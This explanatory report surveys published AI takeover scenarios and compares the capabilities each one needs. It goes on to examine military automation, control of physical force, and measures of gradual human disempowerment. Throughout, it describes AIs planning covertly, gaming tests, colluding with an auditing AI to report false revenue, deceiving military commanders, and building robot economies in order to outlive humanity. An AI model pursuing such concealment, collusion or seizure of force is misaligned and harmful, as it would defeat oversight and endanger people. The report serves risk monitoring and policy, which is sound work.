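In this scenario, AI becomes good enough to do the work of soldiers and officials, institutions adopt it, and a small group makes the AI loyal to itself, then orders it to seize power. The group could secure that loyalty openly, by using AI that answers only to its leader, or secretly, by building the loyalty into systems that other people use. It could also keep the most capable AI to itself and use it for strategy, hacking or weapons development.

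Published sudden-takeover scenarios depend mostly on whom the AI is loyal to. Observers could check who is able to give an AI system instructions, and search its training for hidden loyalties. They would learn much less from a capability test, because an AI that secretly obeys one general could score the same as one that obeys the law.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists human takeover separately from AI takeover, but a coup is a useful comparison because it involves similar capabilities and the harmful intention comes from a person.

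*Catastrophe through Chaos* (2025), by Marius Hobbhahn, who leads Apollo Research, describes a scenario in which many small mistakes, made by people under great pressure, add up to a disaster. Several companies approach very powerful AI at about the same time, governments become alarmed, and the evidence about whether the systems are safe is ambiguous. The disaster could be an AI takeover, a war or something else.

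No step here is clearly the main cause of the takeover. If there is a main cause, it is the pressure to act quickly. Observers would see many warning signs but have no good way to tell which one mattered.

### The scenarios side by side

The table uses four labels. "Required" means the AI can't take over in the scenario as written without this ability. "One option" means something else could serve the same purpose. "Granted" means the takeover needs the ability and people supply it. "Absent" means the ability plays no essential part before people lose the power to reverse the outcome.

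Almost no author sorted their scenarios this way, so the whole table involves interpretation. An asterisk marks the cells most open to reasonable disagreement. Karnofsky's two versions have separate rows because they depend on different things.

| Scenario | AI R&D automation | Covert planning | Cyber intrusion | Persuasion | Weapons design | Control of physical force | Mass deployment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
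| Bostrom | Required | Required | One option | One option | One option* | One option* | Absent |
| *AI 2027*, worse ending | Required | Required | Absent* | Required* | Absent* | Granted | Granted |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Absent* | Required | Required* | One option* | Required | Granted* | Granted* |
| Karnofsky, many AIs | One option | Required | One option | One option | One option | One option | Granted |
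| Karnofsky, few AIs | One option | Required | Required | One option* | One option | One option | Absent |
| Christiano's second failure | Absent | Required* | Absent* | One option | Absent | Granted | Granted |
| Cotra | Required | Required | Required | Absent* | Absent | Granted | Granted |
| Davidson and colleagues (human coup) | One option* | One option | One option | One option | One option | One option* | One option* |
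| Hobbhahn | One option* | One option* | One option* | One option* | One option* | One option* | One option* |

Persuasion is marked "required" for *AI 2027* because the AI uses it to keep the government and public on its side. "One option" would also be defensible, since *AI 2027* describes this as easy because people wanted to deploy the AI anyway. Sable's late leap in intelligence doesn't count as AI R&D automation, because people have already lost most of their ability to resist by then. Hobbhahn's row is almost entirely a judgement, since the scenario is meant to show that many different things could go wrong.

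The claim that every takeover needs some capability holds even in the coup and chaos rows, where no particular ability is necessary but somebody or something must have at least one.

The claim that there is one chokepoint has more support than might be expected. All seven AI takeover scenarios in the table require covert planning, and far fewer require any other single capability. If an AI in these scenarios revealed its intentions too early, people could switch it off, retrain it or stop giving it resources.

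Christiano's row is the weak point because many systems could fail together by responding to the same shock in the same way, without any of them having a plan. His scenario still seems to require some concealment, because the influence-seeking systems have to look trustworthy for years to gain their positions. In the comments under Christiano's post, Kokotajlo similarly compares Bostrom's covert preparation to the way Christiano's systems seek influence by gaming tests, and Bostrom's treacherous turn to the moment when they stop cooperating. But if gaming a test is just a habit that training rewarded, "planning" is too strong a word, and the table has no chokepoint.

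Since covert planning is so hard to test for, a list that leaves it out would be more useful. The short-list claim still holds without it, but only if the list isn't limited to capabilities. Three items cover all seven AI takeover rows:

- **AI R&D automation** covers Bostrom, *AI 2027* and Cotra.
- **Cyber intrusion** covers Yudkowsky and Soares, and Karnofsky's version with few AIs. It also covers Cotra a second time.
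- **Mass deployment** covers Christiano and Karnofsky's version with many AIs.

Monitoring needs to cover AI R&D automation, hacking, and how much of society runs on AI. Apart from covert planning, Bostrom's scenario firmly requires only AI R&D automation, and Karnofsky's cautious world firmly requires only hacking. Christiano's scenario requires only things that people grant to AI, and it becomes possible when enough of society runs on AI. A developer could therefore run excellent tests for hacking and automated research and still miss Christiano's scenario.

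Only one row of the table lists weapons design as a requirement, although many testing programmes feature it prominently. Those tests still have a use, since the main worry about biological weapons in Karnofsky's tripwires is that people will use a model to make them. But a developer whose model passes every weapons test has learned fairly little about the risk of most of these takeovers.

Adding the coup and chaos rows would make the list considerably longer. Neither requires any one particular ability, so capability tests would have to cover every ability that could be used. For coups, it is probably easier to monitor who controls the AI.

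### How speed and human decisions change the requirements

*Distinguishing AI takeover scenarios* (Clarke and Martin, 2021) sorts seven well-known scenarios into fast ones, where AI capabilities jump suddenly, and slow ones, where they improve step by step. The scenarios differ partly because their authors make different assumptions about how fast AI improves and how sensibly people respond. In a follow-up written with Clarke's help, Martin examines each type's assumptions about human decisions, competition and the abilities the AI needs.

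| | Fast scenarios | Slow scenarios |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the AI starts with | Almost nothing | Money, factories, drones or important jobs |
| Abilities it is most likely to need | Persuasion and hacking, to seize what people control | Robotics, drones or biotechnology, to defeat opponents with what it already has |
| Main human decisions | Building the AI, and perhaps releasing it | Automating widely, then carrying on after warnings |
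| Pressure to deploy AI | Matters little after release | Must be strong enough to explain years of deployment |

These assumptions can replace each other. If AI becomes overwhelmingly capable within weeks, people have no time to respond, so the scenario needs no other reason for their failure to do so. A scenario that unfolds over years can involve a much less capable AI, but it needs a reason why people kept giving the AI power. The reasons include profit, military rivalry, lobbying by those who benefit, and real uncertainty about whether anything is wrong.

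Christiano's first failure, in which society slowly goes wrong by pursuing the wrong measurements, is at the far end. Clarke and Martin count it as a takeover scenario, but the AIs need effectively no ability to seize power, because people hand it over. Christiano's second failure falls in between. The AIs turn against people, but they need less ability because they act during a crisis.

Martin also imagines a scenario in which a fairly narrow AI has one very strong capability, such as exceptional skill at manipulation or a particular deadly technology. If society is vulnerable to that capability, the AI could take over without being much better than its rivals at anything else. Tests of general ability would rate it as unremarkable. This is a good reason to keep testing for specific skills, even though most of the table supports monitoring other things.

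Nobody knows how large an advantage an AI would need to take over. One view is that it would have to control a substantial share of the world's wealth, weapons or computing power, because everyone else would oppose it. Another is that it could start with almost nothing, as some powerful people have. Hitler had a tiny share of the world's resources in 1920, and within about twenty years he had enough power to cause a catastrophe. But he did it by gaining control of a state that already had factories and an army, so the example mostly shows how much power a person can gain by taking control of existing resources. It also leaves out the many would-be dictators who failed.

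The right level for a capability threshold can therefore fall over time, even for a model that hasn't changed. A model that is too weak to take over today might be strong enough in five years, once companies have put it in charge of payments, warehouses and security patrols.

Human responses also affect how much warning there is. In another of Christiano's scenarios, an AI that runs a factory colludes with the AI that audits it to report revenue that doesn't exist. People discover the fraud and improve their checks, which is useful if it fixes the underlying problem. But if the new checks only train the systems to avoid visible mistakes, the next warning may come much later. And if both AIs plan far enough ahead, they may never commit the fraud, because they realise they would eventually be caught.

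Whether people would act on warnings is just as uncertain. They have been careful with nuclear weapons, where the danger is obvious and the damage would be immediate. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and in the 1980s broadly agreed that climate change was a problem, yet governments still haven't solved it. AI would be more like climate change if the profits came early, the damage came late and most of the harm fell on other people. In that case, a monitoring system could work perfectly and still not prevent a takeover.

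### Why stories are weak evidence about steps

To make a takeover scenario understandable, its author breaks events into steps, gives each one a cause and usually makes clear when the balance of power shifts. Real events might be much harder to separate. Cotra's five steps look distinct in a list, but a company could hand over its research gradually while agents weakened its monitoring and newer models arrived, and it might never be clear when one step ended and the next began.

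The writing process can add to this impression. *AI 2027* was written one period at a time, by repeatedly asking what would happen next until the story reached an ending. This helps avoid gaps, but it produces a single chain of events. The scenario was meant to be predictively accurate, and it was openly presented as one of many possible futures. By the beginning of 2026, the AI Futures Project thought that several companies would probably be competing for the lead, so it wrote a new version in which OpenBrain has two rivals only a month behind.

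Adding detail to a scenario makes it easier to believe but less likely to be true. If a scenario has five steps and each has an 80% chance of following from the last, the whole scenario has only about a 33% chance. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* therefore requires a separate argument for each step, since good evidence for one doesn't support the rest. That is a fair standard for judging a particular scenario, but as with Sotala's many routes, refuting one doesn't refute the others.

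A step can also be essential to a story without being essential to a takeover. In his talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano told his audience that they could cut almost any single element and some risk would remain. "Required" in the table therefore means required by the story as written. Sable requires a virus because Yudkowsky and Soares wrote about one, but they could have chosen something else.

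Readers may also remember one vivid story and forget the alternatives, a worry the researcher Wei Dai raised in the comments on Christiano's post. He added several scenarios of his own. In one, AI-run companies merge because AIs can coordinate much more easily than people can. Some countries forbid these mergers, but others allow them in order to gain an advantage. A single AI comes to run a whole economy and eventually turns on humanity.

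His example shows that the table needs a column for coordination between AIs. Karnofsky's main version assumes this coordination, Cotra's agents need it, and Wei Dai's merging companies depend on it more than on any ability in the table. A tester who studied one copy of a model at a time could miss it entirely.

The eight scenarios are also not fully independent. Kokotajlo saw Bostrom's pattern in Christiano's story years before co-writing *AI 2027*. Karnofsky draws on Bostrom and Christiano and takes his numbers from Cotra, who wrote another of the eight. Covert planning may appear so often partly because these writers have read and influenced each other.

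A 2021 survey of AI safety and governance researchers, cited by Clarke and Martin, suggests that the three best-known takeover scenarios leave out about half of the risk. The survey asked which scenario would be to blame if AI caused an existential catastrophe. On average, respondents gave 16% to a superintelligence of the kind Bostrom describes, 18% to Christiano's first failure scenario and 16% to his second. They gave another 26% to war and misuse and 25% to "other", though some of the "other" answers were variations on the same scenarios. Researchers' views may have changed since then.

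Most of these scenarios also describe an AI that succeeds. If some AIs attempt a takeover despite poor odds, as Shulman's model allows, several could fail clumsily before any takeover like those above, and their failures would be much easier to notice than a plan that works.

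## Whether a sudden takeover must end in control of physical force

An AI that seizes power eventually has to deal with people who could bomb its data centres. Every sudden takeover may therefore have to include gaining control of physical force. That step would be easier to monitor than planning, since warships and factories are much harder to hide.

To take control of physical force, an AI must defeat, deter or replace the armed people who could stop it, and it must keep its servers and power stations running, with or without human workers. The first requirement, stated this broadly, is part of every takeover almost by definition, because people who are still able and willing to destroy the servers can take power back. But an AI might meet it in several ways, and a monitor would have to watch each of them.

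### Steckler's case that hard power is difficult to seize

*A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (Steckler, 2026) argues that the first part is much harder than most takeover stories suggest. Steckler, a researcher at the AI governance organisation GovAI and former US Army aviation officer, is responding to accounts such as Cotra's, in which rogue agents inside an AI company go on to seize military force. He takes the hacking incidents of 2026 seriously but doubts that they are early steps toward overthrowing governments.

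An AI would have to want this outcome, he says, and people would have to be careless enough to make it possible. The AI would also have to defeat or deter armed forces, using some combination of three approaches:

- **Seizing existing arsenals.** In the most common version, the AI takes over drones and other systems that the military built and then let AI control.
- **Building its own arsenal.** It could construct automated factories, take over existing ones or persuade people to do the manufacturing.
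- **Getting militaries to stand down.** It could threaten or persuade leaders to give the order, or control something so dangerous, such as a nuclear arsenal, that nobody dares to fight back.

His most detailed evidence concerns the first approach. American forces have more than 2 million troops, about 750 bases abroad, thousands of combat aircraft and tanks, and hundreds of warships. Most of this equipment is under physical guard, needs people to operate it and has no internet connection. Steckler was one of hundreds of company commanders, and was responsible for about $400 million worth of helicopters, drones, vehicles and weapons. He says that a swarm of AI agents could have disabled virtually none of it, even if they had controlled all of the internet and the power grid.

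Before an AI could take over such a force, the military would have to replace much of its equipment with technology that is still theoretical, and it replaces equipment slowly. Some American cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, decades after machine guns and motor vehicles had made them obsolete, and the Pentagon's nuclear command system used 8-inch floppy disks until 2019.

*Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, August 2026) describes eight kinds of delay, including technical problems, military culture, procurement and a shortage of factories. In 2023 the Pentagon launched the Replicator Initiative to field several thousand autonomous systems within two years, but it had delivered only hundreds by the August 2025 deadline. In Ukraine, where both armies have strong reasons to automate, all unmanned systems still need at least one human pilot, and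 Ukraine trained over 50,000 drone pilots in 2025. Small drones can't carry the computing power that better autonomy would require. The best object-recognition models that fit on such devices perform roughly 30% worse than the laboratory versions.

### Routes around a locked gate

This is good evidence that an AI couldn't take control of an army by hacking alone, but weaker evidence that it couldn't do so by influencing the army's commanders. Even when a helicopter has no internet connection, its crew follows orders that may be based on an AI system's analysis.

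The US military had a close call of this kind in 2026. According to a September CNN report relayed in *The Real Danger Of AI* (Johnstone, 2026), an AI-assisted intelligence report wrongly stated that a Chinese ship was carrying nuclear weapon components to Iran. American planes were apparently already in the air to attack the ship when human intelligence caught the mistake. The AI made an error and wasn't pursuing a plan, so the incident isn't evidence about whether an AI would try to start a war. It does suggest that false information from an AI can lead a military to launch crewed aircraft. But people stopped the attack in time, and an AI that wanted to command an army this way would have to keep deceiving many people through many orders.

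Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War*, complains that the tech world was too busy with imaginary doomsdays to pay attention. Steckler similarly worries that talk of dramatic takeovers may put off the policymakers and security officials who could deal with nearer dangers, such as poorly controlled AI in military use. Many of the solutions would help with both takeovers and these nearer dangers.

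Nuclear weapons are another case where influence might matter more than hacking. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* explains that American doctrine gives authority over nuclear operations to the president, who may have only minutes to decide how to respond if missiles appear to be on their way. An AI that couldn't launch anything might still affect what the president believed during those minutes. That influence could cause a catastrophe, but it's much harder to see how it would leave an AI in charge afterwards.

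An AI might also be safe from attack without commanding any weapons, if society depended on it as heavily as in Christiano's second failure. If hospitals, food distribution and the power grid all ran on the AI's data centres, generals who could bomb those centres might refuse to, because the attack would kill so many of their own people. Every sudden takeover therefore needs some way to neutralise armed opposition, but not necessarily an AI army.

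### Do the obstacles compound?

Steckler accepts that no single obstacle is insurmountable, but argues that so many things would have to go right for the AI that the worst scenarios are improbable by default. In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, Marcus makes a similar objection to *AI 2027*, finding each successive passage less likely than the last. He also criticises *AI 2027* for offering no serious analysis of alternatives.

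That second criticism matters for Steckler's argument too. Probabilities multiply along a single route, but alternative routes add to the total. Let q be the probability that an AI wants to take over, and let r₁, r₂ and r₃ be the probabilities that each of Steckler's three approaches would then succeed. If the approaches are independent, the probability of a takeover is

q × [1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂)(1 − r₃)].

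As an invented example, suppose each of the three approaches has four steps, and each step has a 50% chance of success. Any one approach then has about a 6% chance of succeeding, but the chance that at least one succeeds is about 18%. If q is 50%, the total is about 9%.

The steps within a route may also depend on each other. In his August paper, Steckler says that a total war with a power such as China would weaken most of the barriers to military AI, though some industrial and technical ones would remain. Suppose five barriers must all fall and each has a 20% chance of falling. If they are independent, the chance that all five fall is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. Now suppose there's a 10% chance of a major war, and each barrier has an 80% chance of falling in a war and about a 13% chance otherwise. Each barrier still has a 20% chance overall, but the chance that all five fall is about 3.3%, about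 a hundred times higher.

None of this makes a takeover likely. Steckler could reply that the routes share an obstacle. An AI that builds its own weapons still has to defeat the existing forces, and one that persuades a president to surrender still needs 2 million troops to obey. A large, crewed and scattered military therefore lowers the chance of success on every route, and he can legitimately multiply by that factor. His argument is convincing against any one detailed story of military conquest. To estimate the total risk, though, he would have to explain how the obstacles are connected, and in particular what would happen to them in a war.

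### Whether militaries are handing over the power

Khursheed and Turner (2026), in *Misaligned AIs could use killer robots to take over*, argue that militaries are themselves giving AI the power it would need for a takeover. If so, the obstacles Steckler describes protect people only until their own governments remove those obstacles.

*Single points of failure in military AI command* (Torges, 2026) explains how this could happen one level at a time. An army works because each level turns a broad order into narrower ones for the level below. "Take the island" becomes instructions to steer a ship or prepare a landing craft. People at every level mostly obey, but they can question an order, carry it out slowly or refuse it if it is clearly illegal. A corrupt order from the top therefore doesn't automatically reach everyone with a weapon.

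AI systems that always obey would remove that protection. It has begun to disappear at the lowest level, where the US Air Force is developing "loyal wingmen", autonomous drones directed by a single crewed aircraft. The next step is a lead drone that receives a goal, such as suppressing the air defences in an area, and assigns tasks to a swarm. If militaries keep automating command, a person may eventually direct a command network made up entirely of machines. A hacker, a general planning a coup or a misaligned AI near the top could then take control of the whole force.

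The danger begins well before that extreme, because it depends on how few people or systems control a decisive share of the force. An unlawful attack with 1,000 drones needs 1,000 willing operators if each controls one drone, but only 20 if each controls 50.

Torges expects competition to encourage this, since a country may feel forced to automate once its rival does. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger now at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, also expects militaries to automate more. In a podcast interview with Luisa Rodriguez recorded in October 2025, he argued that demand for speed would eventually push people out of military decisions, but that this would take decades.

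### Military adoption in late 2026

On 30 September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed up the adoption of drones and robots across the US armed forces. Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the services are also introducing career paths for specialists in autonomous systems. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that an internal memo of 30 November sets a target of 1 October 2027 for the command to begin operating. Such a command requires legislation, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate existing powers if Congress doesn't act.

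These are plans, and the Pentagon missed its Replicator target by a wide margin. Ferguson (2026), in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, describes American forces as still heavily dependent on expensive crewed ships, tanks and aircraft. But Ferguson also says the United States has fallen far behind China in industries such as robots and drones, so American procurement may be a poor guide to where armed forces will first depend on AI.

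Software is spreading faster than autonomous weapons. Steckler's August paper describes Maven, a targeting system that the US military has used in its war with Iran. An official said computer vision raised the number of targets the process could handle from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and adding Anthropic's Claude raised it to 5,000. American forces hit more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day, so the rest of the operation was much slower than the software. AI is also moving into planning. *The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) describes a 2025 exercise at Nellis Air Force Base in which an AI system was assigned to draw up courses of action, a job human planners normally do.

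People still approve the use of force, but their approval may be a weaker check than it appears. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argues that someone who has to approve a thousand targets in a day is only rubber-stamping them. Over a 12-hour shift, that leaves 43 seconds for each. The organisation contrasts this with Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who rightly dismissed a warning of an American missile attack. Petrov had only one alarm to consider, and time to doubt it. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo from an AI policy think tank, similarly warns that such systems can lead to mistaken targets or unintended escalation while a human remains formally in control.

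Pentagon policy could allow this. Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but Steckler points out that "appropriate" is largely subjective. The Pentagon has also cut the staff of its weapons-testing office by nearly 74%. Some officers, however, are wary of the technology. During fighting with the Houthis in 2024, the captain of an American warship delayed installing an AI-based update because of uncertainty about using it in combat.

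Steckler and the people he criticises are therefore each right about a different part of the military. Humans still control most of the weapons, as he says, but the information and recommendations behind their use increasingly come from AI. An AI would have to exploit this reliance through deception, at least until AI controls more of the weapons.

### Robots without nanotechnology

The second part of the step is to keep machines running. Some well-known extinction scenarios rely on nanotechnology, usually microscopic robots that copy themselves. An AI could make them quickly and in secret, kill everyone at once with them, and then use them to supply its energy and computing. Many people consider this far-fetched and dismiss the risk of extinction along with it.

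But an AI that wanted to outlive humanity could do so with ordinary robots. Suppose it gains control of one country through a human figurehead and has robots there build more robots until they can mine, manufacture and generate electricity without human help. It then attacks the rest of humanity with several engineered diseases at once, nuclear weapons against bunkers and drones against the survivors. If it attacked before the robots were ready, the power would fail and the AI would shut down soon after its victims died.

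How much infrastructure this takes is unclear. At one extreme, a single robot with some solar panels might build a second from scrap, and the two could build more, though each generation would probably be less precise than the last and the original robot would wear out. Computer chips are probably the hardest part. Slower and simpler methods than those of the most advanced chip factories might be enough, but even those require a large supply chain. One informal estimate is that building a self-sufficient robot economy would take about a year. That looks optimistic given Steckler's evidence that the United States can't quickly replace even the Chinese batteries and other parts in its drones.

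An AI that only wants to rule would not need most of this, or the self-sufficiency on RAND's list, because it could pay people to work and even fight for it. Police officers already arrest people because a computer shows a warrant, without needing to know who entered it. Even an AI that killed everyone might not need visible factories if it had nanotechnology or some other unforeseen means.

### Whether anyone could watch for it

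A step is useful for monitoring if people can name it in advance, measure it, see it early enough and act on it. Physical force largely meets the first condition, because drones, command software and automated factories are easy to name, even if they don't cover every way of neutralising an army.

Measuring AI control of physical force is harder than counting autonomous weapons. As the Hoover Institution points out, the Patriot air defence system, the Navy's Close-In Weapon System and smart anti-ship mines can, once activated, engage targets without further human action. They have done so for decades without any AI in the modern sense. A count of autonomous weapons would include these systems but miss an AI that chose targets for crewed bombers. It is more useful to ask, as Torges does, how few people or systems control a decisive share of the force.

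| What to watch | Who could see it | When it would appear | Main problem |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of autonomous weapons | Armed forces, legislators and partly the public | Already visible | Includes old systems that pose little takeover risk |
| How few people or systems control a decisive share of the force | Armed forces and legislators with clearance | Probably years before full automation | Classified, and hard to define |
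| AI in targeting and planning | Armed forces and their suppliers | Already visible | Formal human approval can hide how much people rely on it |
| Factories and power stations that run without people | Owners, customers and governments | Possibly after people have lost control | Looks like ordinary economic growth |

All four rows concern access and dependence, which dangerous-capability evaluations don't measure. The armed forces know most about the first three but have reasons to keep that information secret. The public knows about the November memo because a reporter obtained it.

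Control of physical force is close to useless as a sign that an attack has begun, because in both Cotra's sequence and *AI 2027* the AI gains it only after it has the upper hand. But monitoring it could give years of notice that a country is becoming more vulnerable, because armies and factories change slowly. Those same delays make Steckler sceptical of a takeover.

Such a measure would rise whether or not any AI had harmful goals, so a government couldn't use it to tell that a takeover was coming. It could still justify precautions, and Torges proposes three kinds, all based on how countries protect nuclear weapons. Armed forces can use cryptography to make sure orders are genuine. They can limit how much of the force any one person or system can reach, and avoid giving every unit the same weakness, for example by not running all of them on one model. They can also require more than one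 party to approve a major use of force, or let subordinates refuse illegal orders.

Torges expects commanders to welcome the first two, which protect their control from hackers and misaligned AI, but often to resist the third, because it limits what they can do themselves.

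## What could be measured during a gradual loss of control

Most things that would change during a gradual loss of control, such as the number of people who control an army, are facts about a country, and no test of an AI model would reveal them. Suppose banks in two countries use the same model. In one country, loan officers ask it for advice and often disagree with it. In the other, the banks have dismissed their loan officers, and the model decides who gets a loan. The model would get the same score on a capability test in both countries, but counting the loan officers would reveal the difference.

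Tests of models may therefore miss gradual disempowerment that other kinds of monitoring could detect. Governments and researchers can also measure social conditions, such as how much of the work people still do, who makes decisions and where the state gets its money. Kulveit and colleagues propose measures for each of the three domains they discuss.

| Domain | Proposed measures |
| --- | --- |
| Economy | Labour's share of GDP; AI's share of GDP, as a separate category; the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI; how much money AI spends unsupervised |
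| Culture | The proportion of widely consumed content created mainly by AI; how common and how deep relationships between people and AI are |
| State | The complexity of legislation; the role of AI in courts, policymaking and security; whether democratic processes still influence outcomes |

Some researchers also want to track effects between domains, such as AI's role in lobbying. Some of these figures already exist, but others would require new statistics.

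### Labour's share of income

Labour's share of income, the part paid to workers as wages and benefits, is the best-measured item in the table. It would fall towards zero if AI did nearly all the work.

Workers' share of the US economy is at a record low. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts it at 52.8% for businesses outside farming in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. Another measure covers the whole economy but counts only what employees receive. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) puts that share at 49.6% in the third quarter. This year is on track to be the first since records began in 1929 in which employees get less than half.

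Most of the decline in U.S. workers' share of income happened before today's AI existed. Phillips (2026), in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, charts the business-sector series back to 1947. The share reached 66.2% in late 1960 and has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010, so recent AI could account for only the last few percentage points.

Even those points have other possible causes. In *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*, a 2026 post, the economist Jared Bernstein gives a simple formula:

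change in labour's share = growth in pay − inflation − growth in productivity.

In the second quarter of 2026, hourly pay in American businesses rose at an annual rate of 2.4%, prices at 7.4% and productivity at 1.2%. Labour's share therefore fell at an annual rate of about 6%, or roughly 0.8 percentage points over the quarter. Most of the fall came from prices rising faster than pay, which Bernstein connects to a war. AI might still be holding pay down, but people worked slightly more hours than a year earlier, and hours would probably have fallen if AI were replacing workers on a large scale.

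Tax rules affect the long-term trend too. American business owners can often pay less tax by taking their earnings as profit instead of salary. Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick, whose research Bernstein cites, attribute about a third of the decline to this relabelling. A surgeon who owns a clinic could do the same work as before but have some of her income counted as capital instead of labour.

After adjusting for some business taxes, the data provider Haver Analytics finds that the share fell from 69% in 2000 to 61% in 2022. It concludes from data up to early 2026 that the dramatic further fall many people expect from AI "hasn't happened yet". That seems right, although the data stop just before the sharp fall in the second quarter.

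### Taxes from work

Another indicator is the share of government revenue that comes from taxing work, because a government funded mainly by AI profits may have less reason to listen to its citizens. Finance ministries already publish revenue by type of tax, so a rough version is easy to calculate.

Tax categories only imperfectly show how much a government depends on workers, though. Many American business owners pay personal income tax on their profits, so revenue from that tax could hold steady while the government came to depend more on profits and less on wages. A stock market boom could make the government look less dependent on workers for a few years without anyone losing a job, because investors would pay more tax on their gains. A new sales tax would have a similar effect.

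*AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) suggests how large a change to look for. In its model, each additional percentage point of automation in a sector lowers labour's share there by one point. One point is roughly what five to ten years of past technological change produced. A ten-point increase in automation across the private sector would lower labour's share in the European Union by about 8 to 10 points, depending on how public services respond. These figures are illustrations rather than forecasts. A one-point change would be hard to distinguish from the effect of an ordinary tax reform. A ten-point change would be obvious, but much of the tax base would already have moved by then.

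### Decisions without human review

Eighteen percent of American firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, according to census figures reported in *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026). These firms tended to be larger, so the share rises to 32% when weighted by employment.

The number of firms using AI is a poor guide to how many decisions people have handed over to it. A firm that uses a chatbot to tidy up its emails counts the same as one that lets AI set prices and choose suppliers, so the figure could double just because more firms started using chatbots for email.

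How often reviewers overrule an AI is a better measure of human oversight than how many of its decisions they review, because approval can become a reflex, as it may for officers who approve a thousand targets a day. But if the overrule rate falls from 20% to 2%, the AI may have improved or the reviewers may have stopped checking. A company could find out which by adding some recommendations it knows to be wrong and counting how many the reviewers catch. Airports already test baggage screeners this way, by showing them fake images of weapons.

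Governments could run the same test on benefit decisions or draft regulations. Kulveit and colleagues suggest the complexity of legislation as a rough measure of whether people can still understand the law. The test would probably be more informative, because tax codes became very complicated without AI.

### Advice and companionship

*Who's in Charge?* measures how AI affects the people who talk to it. Two Anthropic researchers, Mrinank Sharma and Miles McCain, wrote it with two of Kulveit's co-authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud. Using a tool designed to protect users' privacy, they had AI models classify 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025.

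Some researchers call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that the person's beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Suppose someone who loves a local forest asks an AI to write their public comment on a plan to clear it, and the comment doesn't reflect what they think. Their beliefs and values are intact, but their action doesn't fit their values.

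A transcript rarely reveals what someone truly values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They looked for three kinds:

- **Reality distortion:** the AI could give the user false beliefs, for example by confirming a delusion about a government plot.
- **Value judgement distortion:** the user lets the AI decide what is right or wrong, or whether a partner is a bad person.
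- **Action distortion:** the user hands over personal decisions, for example by sending messages that the AI has scripted word for word.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, reality distortion, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. The other two kinds each occurred in more than 1 in 10,000. About 1 in 300 conversations showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for instance because of a mental health crisis. Around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, compared with under 1% of those about software.

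In some conversations, the harm seemed to have already happened. Users had apparently adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and acted against their own values in 0.018%. Some told the AI that they regretted sending a message it had written. Sharma and colleagues think these rates are probably too low, because people who regret following the AI's advice may never come back to say so.

Even low rates can involve many people. If a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would have severe potential for reality distortion.

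The researchers also classified over 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with the potential for disempowerment became more common, with a sharp increase around June 2025. New Claude models came out at about that time, but users may also have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or different people may have started giving ratings. As models make fewer basic mistakes, complaints about those mistakes make up less of the sample, so personal conversations can seem more common. A shift towards riskier topics can't explain the whole increase, because the rates also rose within those topics.

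Users gave conversations with potential for disempowerment better ratings than average. A company that relied on complaints to find this problem would miss much of it, and might make it worse by training its models on user ratings. Ratings were below average when users had apparently acted against their values, probably because many regretted it.

### What the study can say about society

The study covers one company's chatbot, and other products have different users with different habits. It also looks at each conversation separately, so it can't show how many people are affected or whether someone becomes more dependent over several months. The automatic ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, so a model that rated every moderate case as severe could still meet this loose standard.

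The study's main limitation is that it measures something different from gradual disempowerment, and better data wouldn't fix that. A person who loses their job to AI, understands why and acts on their own values is not situationally disempowered, but they have lost some influence over the economy. Software development made up about 40% of the conversations and was one of the safest topics by the study's measure. It may also be the topic where AI is taking over the most human work. Even if every conversation with Claude were healthy, the process that Kulveit and colleagues describe could continue unchanged.

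The study shows that a company can measure its chatbot's influence on users at a large scale. Kulveit and colleagues call for this kind of monitoring, and Sharma's team has published its prompts so that other companies can repeat the analysis. If several companies did so every few months, it would be much easier to tell whether people were becoming more dependent on AI or one company's user base had merely changed.

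Measuring dependence on chatbots for news would need a different method. A useful survey would cover both how many people get their news from a chatbot and what they do when it disagrees with another source, because someone who compares its summary with two newspapers is much less dependent on it than someone who reads nothing else.

### Why these indicators make poor tripwires

A law might restrict automation once labour's share of income fell below 55%. The United States is already below that level in the series Phillips uses, but by Haver's measure the share was still 61% in 2022. The law would have to specify which measure to use, and that choice could have a larger effect than several years of AI progress on whether the restriction applied.

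There is also no agreed reason to choose 55%. Kulveit and colleagues list the points at which human influence becomes critically weak as an open research question. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes a scale of human agency from 0 (no meaningful agency) to 1 (strong and effective influence). People scoring a society on this scale must decide which forms of influence matter and whose interests count, so two people who agree on every fact could still give different scores.

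An early fall in labour's share of income also doesn't reveal where it will settle. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), the share dips as AI spreads and then settles somewhere between about 40% and 60%, depending on how many new tasks for people replace the automated ones.

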